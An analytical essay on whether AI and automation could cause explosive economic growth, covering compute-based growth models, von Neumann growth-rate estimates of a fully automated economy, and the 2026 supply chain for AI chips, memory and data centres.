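Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues object that this hides important parts of the transition to AGI. They note that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have done much better since, with Luduvice and Pinheiro finding that prices fell 27 percent a year. Still, cheaper hardware explains only part of the recent growth in compute. Between 2014 and 2023, better hardware made the computing behind language models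 45 times more efficient, but Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the progress to buying more hardware.

Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Trammell and Korinek report that information-processing equipment of all kinds accounts for less than 2 percent of US output. If compute doubles every ten months while its price falls by 27 percent a year, spending has to rise by about 68 percent a year. Starting from 2 percent of output, it would reach 20 percent in four to five years. Once spending can't take a larger share of output, compute can grow only as fast as output growth and further efficiency gains allow.

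Restrepo's model also has no separate trucks, power stations or robot arms, so he suggests reading Q, or compute, as a bundle that includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. This keeps the algebra simple but obscures how one input can hold back the others. If a robot needs a chip, a body and electricity in fixed proportions, the bundle grows only as fast as the slowest of the three, and chips that double every ten months would soon pile up unused. The claim that output follows compute is therefore much more plausible for a purely digital service than for building houses.

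Finally, the formula assumes that doubling people and compute doubles output, even without more land or minerals. Korinek and Suh work out a version in which a fixed input earns a tenth of income. Under their formula, a thousandfold increase in machines would raise output about five hundredfold and halve wages. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee for total wages fails if other resources are scarce, though he argues that AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, which helps people who own some of those resources.

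### Growth when output pays for compute

The natural repair is to let people buy compute with part of what the economy produces. Suppose they spend a share s of output on it, a unit costs p, and a share d of the stock is lost each year. Once human work is a negligible part of the total, output is A × Q, and compute and output both grow at the rate

g = s × A / p − d

This is the AK model with compute as the capital. Compute alone no longer determines how fast the economy grows, because the growth of compute depends on how much people save, what chips cost and how long the chips last.

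In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the economy grows by 18 percent a year after full automation, but people save 56 percent of output. If they saved 20 percent and nothing else changed, the formula would give no growth, because new investment would only replace the 10 percent of capital that wears out each year.

If p keeps falling, growth speeds up. Suppose compute produces output worth its own price in six months, 20 percent of that output is saved, and 30 percent of compute is lost each year. Compute then grows by 10 percent a year. At the rate of price decline found for AI chips, p halves every 2.2 years, so growth rises to 50 percent a year after one halving and 130 percent after two. This is a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It lasts only as long as chips keep getting cheaper and nothing else runs short.

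Epoch AI includes constraints of this kind in *GATE*. Progress in both hardware and software slows as each approaches a maximum, and buying compute faster makes it more expensive, with costs that rise more than quadratically. With an illustrative exponent of three and scaling factor of one in the cost formula, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs about 10 percent more than the list price, while doubling it in a year costs 2.3 times the list price.

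Epoch AI also assumes that 30 percent of the compute stock disappears every year, which probably overstates the loss, since obsolete chips can still compute.

More efficient programs also help, and they can run on all the chips that already exist, whereas a new chip design improves only the chips that people buy from then on. If software doubles the work each operation does, the effective stock of compute doubles without any investment in new chips. Epoch AI cites estimates that the computation needed to train a neural network to a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months.

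Compute might also be only a temporary limit on growth. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that lets machines do many new tasks before anyone has built the compute for them. At first that compute earns far more than other capital, so all new investment goes into it. As it accumulates, its return falls to the normal level, and investors then build it alongside other kinds of capital. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

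### Compute in scientific research

Restrepo extends the model to research, where compute improves the technology that all production uses. In standard models, the number of researchers limits progress, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances, at a rate Restrepo calls β. If β is 3, which corresponds to an estimate for the whole US economy that Trammell and Korinek quote, doubling the level of technology means the next 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research effort.

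When compute can do all the research, technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, and output grows at

g = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 30 percent a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 40 percent. Output would grow by only 30 percent a year if all the compute went into production, and by only 10 percent if it all went into research. The best long-run share of compute for research is below 1/(1 + β), which is a quarter here, though an economy that starts with too little research should give it a larger share at first.

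Growth of this kind could continue even with a shrinking population, but it doesn't accelerate. Restrepo concludes that AI in science need not cause explosive economic growth, because that would require explosive growth in compute.

His conclusion depends on compute growing at a constant rate. If people instead spend a fixed share of output on compute, better technology raises output, so they can buy more compute and do more research with it. With β at 3 and chips that don't wear out, growth would eventually become ten times as fast with each ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and output would become infinite in finite time.

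Korinek and Suh prove a similar result for a more general economy with a fixed saving rate and capital that doesn't wear out. Once production is close enough to full automation, even a small amount of automation in research is enough for a singularity. Their proof leaves out fixed inputs, which they think would likely hold back both production and research eventually.

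## How fast machines could build more machines

In the AK model, an economy of machines might grow 2 percent a year or 35 percent, depending on how much output each unit of capital yields. Government statistics on how much equipment each industry has, and what goes into making it, can narrow that range.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate from such figures the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is called the von Neumann growth rate. No real economy reaches it, because people consume part of what they make.

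### Steel and machines

In a simple hypothetical economy, robots do all the work at no cost, and the only products are steel and machines. Each machine in the steel mill makes 5 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine factory uses 5 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Each machine at the works uses up the steel from one machine at the mill, so the economy grows fastest with half its machines in each place. If it starts with 100 machines, the 50 at the mill make 250 tonnes of steel in a year, and the 50 at the works turn that steel into 50 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, which leaves 140. A year later there are 196. This maximum steady growth rate, 40 percent a year, is called the von Neumann growth rate.

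The true growth rate is less than 45 percent a year, because the mill has to grow as well as the works. Counting only the works would give 90 percent, because each machine there builds one machine a year and a tenth wear out.

An economy with the wrong mix of machines grows more slowly at first. Suppose 90 machines are stuck at the mill and 10 are at the works. In the first year the works builds 10 machines, just enough to replace those that wear out. If every new machine goes to the works, the total grows by 9 percent in the second year, 23 percent in the third and 39 percent in the fourth. By then the economy is close to its balanced growth path, on which every sector grows at the same rate.

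### From two sectors to four hundred

For a whole economy, the calculation starts from the fact that everything an industry makes has to go somewhere. If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, other industries use it up as material, add it to their capital or replace worn-out capital with it:

x = Ux + gCx + Wx

Here x is the list of each industry's output and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of an industry's output, U gives the materials it uses up, C the capital it needs, and W the capital it wears out in a year. In the example, building m machines a year takes m machines at the works and another m at the mill, so output has to cover growth and wear on 2m machines. That gives m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g is 0.4. With hundreds of industries, a computer solves the same equation for both the growth rate and the mix of industries that sustains it.

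The data come from input-output tables, which list in dollars what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied the method to full automation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined the 2017 tables for 398 American industries with official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, then added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent. He assumed that technology stays as it is, except that machines do all the work.

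If that work were free, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. In this model, new capital starts producing as soon as it is built, so growth compounds within the year, and output rises by 84 percent in a year and doubles in 1.1 years. In coarser data, the rate is 0.54 for the United States and between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France) for 15 other rich countries, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

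Most plants stand idle for much of the week. In emergency operation, plants work around the clock as in wartime but still stop for maintenance, and the rate rises to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects robot factories to fall between these two rates.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent.

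### What machine workers cost

Binder adds two industries to the 398 to account for the cost of robots and computers. One makes robot bodies, with a recipe blended from machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. The other runs data centres and sells computing to all the other industries.

He assumes a future price of $30,000 for a humanoid robot body. A worker paid $30 an hour for every hour of the year would earn about $260,000, so a robot that did the same work would pay for itself in about six weeks. He estimates that humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies build them in small numbers. The robots use much the same parts as cars, so mass production should make them far cheaper. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid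 for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

For computing, he uses a central estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. It could replace about 130 workers, partly because people work only 2,000 hours a year and a server can run day and night. That comes to about $3,300 of data centre for each worker replaced.

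At these prices, paying for machine workers lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 in emergency operation. Robot-making would be 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Most of the economy's effort would go into ordinary machinery, metal and buildings.

### Depletion, clean power and construction time

Mining needs more equipment as the best deposits run out. Copper is probably the tightest constraint among the metals. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, it would fall to 0.25 percent and mining would need twice as much equipment per tonne. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and metal mining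 is a small part of the growing economy. He estimates that the total effect would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

Oil is a harder limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding the stock fivefold would take more than remains. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

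An all-electric economy would grow more slowly, because clean power requires more capital. Before accounting for construction delays, the growth rate in emergency operation falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the electricity, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, both at projected 2030 costs. Four hours of batteries wouldn't last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would cost more.

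Construction time matters more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, materials locked up in a building site for two years miss more than two doublings. When capital takes T years to enter service, the growth rate becomes

g = a × e^(−gT)

where a is the rate without any delay. With a at 0.70 and an average delay of 0.3 years, g is 0.59. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder assumes a delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

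The table adds his adjustments one after another. The figures are growth rates per year.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do today | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
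| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years in emergency operation and in about 9 months with plants running all week.

I would trust the third row least. Binder intends it to cover the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores, but his own all-electric figures are much lower. With the same construction delays, the economy that runs on solar panels and batteries grows at a rate of roughly 0.40, doubling every 21 months.

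### How much people would have to save

The last row of the table uses a standard formula for how much of its output a society should reinvest, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2. The figures in the table match a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 10 percent a year. That discount rate is high and might reflect a fear of war or some other disaster. With these values, output doubles every 2.2 years in emergency operation and every 1.2 years with plants running all week.

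These rates equal annual growth of 38 and 77 percent, above the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. The comparison is loose because Binder measures physical output, not GDP. He does not convert one into the other because prices would change radically when machines make everything.

For the economy to grow this fast, people would have to reinvest 54 to 60 percent of net output, which is what is left after replacing worn-out capital. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces old capital. The growth rate is roughly proportional to the share reinvested. If people reinvested a fifth of net output, the automated economy would grow by about 12 percent a year in emergency operation and 21 percent with plants running all week. For it to grow by 30 percent a year, they would have to reinvest about 44 percent in the first case and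 28 percent in the second.

People would have a reason to save more once a shortage of workers no longer held down the return on capital, since a dollar invested could become two within about a year. But explosive growth in this model depends partly on an assumption about how much people will save, which engineering data can't settle.

### The years of rebuilding

These rates all apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy is like the example with 90 machines stuck at the mill, because it has many shops, offices and homes but few plants that make machine tools.

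The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates the change with 71 industries. Each year, a planner decides what to build without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Utilities, which include electricity, grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of how much the whole economy has grown.

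If people invest half of output and new capital takes half a year to enter service, utilities double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The first doubling takes four to five years over the combinations of saving and delay that he finds most plausible, and almost seven with 30 percent invested and a one-year delay. Investing more than 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, since people still use most of them and a house is of little use in building a factory.

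The number of robots isn't the obstacle. In emergency operation, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. A supply-chain study found companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Even a small automated sector would grow quickly. In a simpler calculation, investors put 13 percent of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the economy after about five years, or after about twelve if investors put in only 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

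The simulation starts with automation technology that already works everywhere, and its planner makes no mistakes. Real investors would need time to learn what to build. But companies will probably have expanded chip-making, power supply and robotics before machines can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

### Forethought's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar starting speed by simpler methods, then ask how far growth could accelerate. They expect three stages.

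In the first, AI can do office work but not manual work, so it directs human labourers, for example by watching each worker through a phone camera and giving advice. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would triple firms' productivity, and office staff moving into manual work would double the number of manual workers.

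That looks too high, because it assumes that equipment and materials would be available for all the extra work, and because the gain from better management is doubtful. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

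In the second stage, robots replace the labourers, and factories can reproduce themselves without people. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half their stock of buildings and equipment, so that stock could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Like an estimate based only on the machine works, this method leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to grow alongside the factories, but Binder's method includes them.

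The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this difficulty, and for free AI labour in design and management, brings the estimate back to about a year. The paper gives this method less weight.

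Their third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble objects almost atom by atom. They argue from biology that such machines might double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

The fall in doubling time from one year to a few weeks depends on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as companies make more of something. If robots become half as expensive to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Across the economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. The first three doublings would then take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on. All the doublings together would take no more than six years, which makes this a Type II explosion until growth reaches some physical limit.

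Davidson and Hadshar calculate that Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies have ever made. By the time that many existed, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours. They acknowledge that considering only robots is a weakness of this calculation. Companies have made so few robots that there is room for about 30 more doublings, but they have been building power stations and factories for over a century, so fewer doublings remain for those. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, which is 10 to 13 doublings. If power stations started with a doubling time of one year and followed the same experience curve as robots, their doubling time would fall to between two and five weeks.

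### Whether today's average plant is a fair guide

The growth rates in the table are based on the average American plant of 2017, which was designed for well-paid human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists or has existed.

The most certain gain comes from dropping what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This and faster construction bring the rate in emergency operation to 0.88. A less certain gain comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because it will be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its working life.

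Older production methods could also help. The American economy's von Neumann growth rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital used per unit of output. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers, which might tie up less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five, and so be the better design if robots are cheap.

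He lets the model use the cheapest method from five different years for 97 comparable goods, such as aluminium and electricity. With the other changes, this brings the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. His central estimate is between 1 and 2, a doubling every four to eight months. These figures leave out depletion and consumption, and comparing a 1947 product with a 2017 one gets less reliable the more the product has changed. The figures also assume faster construction and no time spent on permits.

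Delays in putting new capital into service would limit how much higher productivity speeds up growth. If all capital took a year to enter service, making it ten times as productive would only about triple the growth rate, from 0.57 to 1.75 per year.

Industry averages can also make growth look easier than it is. A table with 398 industries treats each one as if it made a single product, which hides the parts that are hard to make. Advanced chips are the most disputed example.

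### Brain-sized computers and advanced chips

The cost of replacing a worker with compute is the least certain number in the model. The estimate Binder uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, also calls the computing requirements highly uncertain. It adds that a surge in demand could raise hardware prices, though better technology would very likely lower them again.

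If robots and compute both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the growth rate in emergency operation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for depletion and delays. He writes in his later essay that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of two fifths. The economy would still double in a year and a half.

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites is 10^18 operations per second, a thousand times the figure used here. At that level, replacing a worker would take over $3 million of data centre at today's prices, so hiring a person for $70,000 a year would be cheaper. In a reply to a reader, Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

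Even if chips are cheap enough, companies might not be able to make them fast enough. An engineer at one of Samsung's American chip factories argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent to only about 17 or 18 percent over the next two to three years. Humanoid robots would add little, because advanced chip factories are already automated apart from repairs. Manufacturers have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why chips fail, and a single run can take months. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each one takes months to assemble.

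Slow chip production could then hold back machine labour as a whole. djbinder answers that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. He adds that he hasn't investigated the question in detail.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The engineer describes the first few years with existing suppliers, while the von Neumann rate applies to an economy already rebuilt for growth, so each could be right about its own period. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent speed-up a guess from personal experience, and the estimate assumes that ASML and its suppliers expand hardly faster than they do now. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip-making over the next decade, but full automation would remove that limit.

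Robots may not need many new chips at first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if a brain needs 10^15 operations per second, Nvidia's AI chips of early 2026 could already run half of the 20 million robots in the fourth year. If a brain needs a thousand times as many, chips would run short almost immediately.

### Who would want so much output

Hammond's pizzeria runs out of hungry customers, and this kind of shortage of demand is a bigger problem for an economy that doubles every year or two. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Cheap production would also create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

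At a growth rate of 0.32, though, output rises tenfold in about seven years. A poor family's needs also add to demand only if it has income to spend, and full automation could leave most income with the owners of machines. The reply holds for the first decade if owners or governments share the proceeds. After that, growth would depend on new wants.

Output can also grow without consumers if factory owners mainly want more factories. Binder describes two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years. The first would also have an advantage in weapons, so governments that fear each other would have a strong reason to keep consumption down. This answers the objection in the case of an arms race, but in a peaceful world, owners who already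 have everything they want might well stop building.

Governments could also forbid such growth. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with him commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. His argument about competition does address likelihood, but it is much less precise than the growth calculation. A country that went ahead alone would at first need advanced chips from abroad, and the governments that controlled the supply could delay its growth for years.

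## Chips, data centres and the money to build them

In late 2026, AI companies want more chips than the industry can make, and suppliers expect the shortage to last for years. A working AI chip depends on separate industries that make the circuit-printing machines, the processors and the memory, so the slowest of them limits how many chips can be produced.

### From lithography machines to data centres

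The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for the year. It planned to raise this by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent in 2028, to about 110. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company now expects to fall short of demand in both years even so. Some customers are already interested in machines for 2029 and 2030.

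A 30 percent rise in machine deliveries would increase chip output by less than 30 percent, because the new machines join a much larger number already at work. The Samsung engineer cited earlier puts normal growth in advanced chip capacity at 14 percent a year. If that growth came entirely from new machines, ASML's plans would raise it to about 16 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2028. Upgrades to existing machines would add to this.

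TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips, is spending $60 to $64 billion on new capacity this year. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way (Zhang 2026, *TSMC's Earnings Call*). One of them, a factory announced in October for its second-newest generation of chips, should start production in the first half of 2028. Output of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, should double in 2027 (Zheng 2026, *TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a Record*). But TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. The company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (Park 2026, *TSMC Sees No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand*). It says it reached this view after checking whether its customers have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips they want.

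The processor then has to sit next to its memory in a single package so that data can move between them fast enough. TSMC's lines for this kind of packaging, called CoWoS, should handle about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The wait for the equipment is at least seven to nine months, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

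The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix of South Korea, the world's second-largest memory maker, supplies it to Nvidia.

Finally, the chips need data centres. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. It can draw 1.1 gigawatts, and finding that much electricity is a separate problem.

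| Stage | Capacity in 2026 | Planned growth | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | about 65 a year | 30% in 2027, possibly 30% or more in 2028 | customers discussing 2029 and 2030 |
| Advanced processors (TSMC) | $60–64 billion of investment | 2-nanometre output doubles in 2027 | about a year and a half for the newly announced factory |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | about 130,000 wafers a month by year-end | at least 200,000 in 2027, 260,000 by 2028 | seven to nine months or more for equipment |
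| Memory (SK Hynix) | effectively sold out to 2029 | about 25% for the whole market for working memory in 2027 | shortage expected through 2030 |

### Why memory is the tightest stage

SK Hynix's customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Dong (2026), in *Demand Is Twice Supply*, reports from the company's October call with investors that it has effectively sold all the HBM and ordinary working memory it can make until 2029. Fourteen large customers have signed contracts that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. These contracts typically last five years and are backed by deposits.

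These statements alone would be weak evidence, because a seller benefits if customers believe that supplies are running out. The company's accounts are stronger evidence. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports quarterly revenue 328 percent higher than a year earlier and an operating margin of 80 percent, so customers pay five times what the products cost to make and sell. No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, so most of the extra revenue must come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products.

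Chip designers are also economising on memory. Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight. The same number of memory chips then makes 50% more stacks, so the designers can complete more processors. SK Hynix's managers attributed the change to the shortage.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processors and its CoWoS packaging were also in short supply in September. Memory can be ranked as scarcer still because it is growing more slowly. Packaging capacity could rise by half in 2027, while SK Hynix expects the market for working memory to grow by only about a quarter. TSMC's operating margin of 59 percent, which is lower than SK Hynix's, is weaker evidence for that ranking, since TSMC may keep prices down to please long-standing customers.

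HBM output can grow faster than this if memory makers produce less for other devices. The memory shortage has already squeezed the profits of companies that make phones, PCs and game consoles, and put pressure on them to raise prices (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

### The world's stock of AI compute

Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022 that can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple, low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Other chips count in proportion to their maximum speed. By this measure, the chips sold up to the start of 2026 total more than 15 million units, or about 3 × 10^22 operations per second (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the method). They need over 10 gigawatts of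 electricity, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that pace, capacity would reach 50 million units by the end of 2026.

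Spending figures suggest a somewhat lower total. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $1 trillion would buy 20 million more, bringing the total to 35 million. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so the true figure probably lies between the two totals.

The growth has three sources:

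- **More spending.** If the price of a given amount of compute falls by 27 percent a year, as Luduvice and Pinheiro found for 2013 to 2024, spending has to grow 2.4-fold a year to explain a 3.3-fold rise in compute. This makes spending responsible for about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.
- **Better chips.** The same fall in price means that a dollar buys 37 percent more compute each year, which explains the remaining quarter. Soaring memory prices may have reduced this gain since 2024.
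- **More efficient algorithms.** These come on top of the 3.3-fold growth, because they let the same chips do more. If the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, the range given earlier for training neural networks, the work that the world's chips can do grows about six- to eightfold a year.

Savings can be much larger for people who use an AI system that has already been trained. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. That figure reflects better algorithms, cheaper hardware and smaller models, so it can't simply be added to the other figures.

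An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, predicted slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, with chips improving 1.35-fold and their number growing 1.65-fold. Even this is far faster than the growth of chip-making capacity. The difference comes from AI taking factory space from other products, which can't go on for long. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already provides 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones provide 21 percent. If high-performance computing took over the rest of TSMC's production, revenue from it would rise by less than half at present prices.

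If AI had already taken all the advanced capacity it could get, its compute would grow only as fast as capacity expanded and chips improved. If capacity grew by 18 percent a year and chips improved by 35 percent a year, compute would grow by about 60 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. AI developers can keep increasing their share for a few years by renting more of these companies' chips, but after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

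### Rental prices and rationing

Companies that don't own AI chips rent them by the hour, so rental prices show how scarce the chips are. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, although the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, a chip rented out all year would bring in about $24,000.

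At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per chip, an owner who expects chip prices to fall by 30 percent a year and wants a 5 percent return needs each chip to earn about $17,500 in the first year, plus the cost of electricity and staff. Four years after its launch, an H100 in constant use earns more than that, but it would not if it stood idle for a third of the time.

Newer chips show more signs of scarcity. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so each operation costs between a fifth and a half more than on the H100, although a new generation would normally make operations cheaper. The comparison is rough because the prices are six weeks apart and come from different measures, and the B200 also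 has more memory.

Prices don't reflect all of the scarcity, because the largest suppliers also ration what they sell. TSMC's prices are too low to bring demand down to its supply, so it decides how much advanced capacity each customer gets, and Nvidia and Apple receive the most. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have turned to the packaging firm Amkor and the chipmaker UMC for capacity that TSMC can't provide. TSMC is considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20 percent, according to an unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

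### Developers cut off from chips

Some developers can't get enough advanced chips at any price. The United States restricts their export to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

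The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot would still have its engineers, its algorithms and whatever chips it could buy in China, so its estimate suggests that these would keep development going but are a poor replacement for lost compute. The rule is too new to have tested the estimate, and a company that opposes a restriction has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

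### Why spending can't keep growing this fast

Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy for ever, so the important question is how soon it has to slow. If AI investment starts at 1 percent of output and grows by 60 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent, investment reaches 30 percent of output in about eight years. The table also shows how much new compute the money would buy each year if prices kept falling by 27 percent a year.

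| Years from the start | AI investment as a share of output | Compute bought that year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 23 |
| 6 | 14% | 110 |
| 8 | 34% | 530 |

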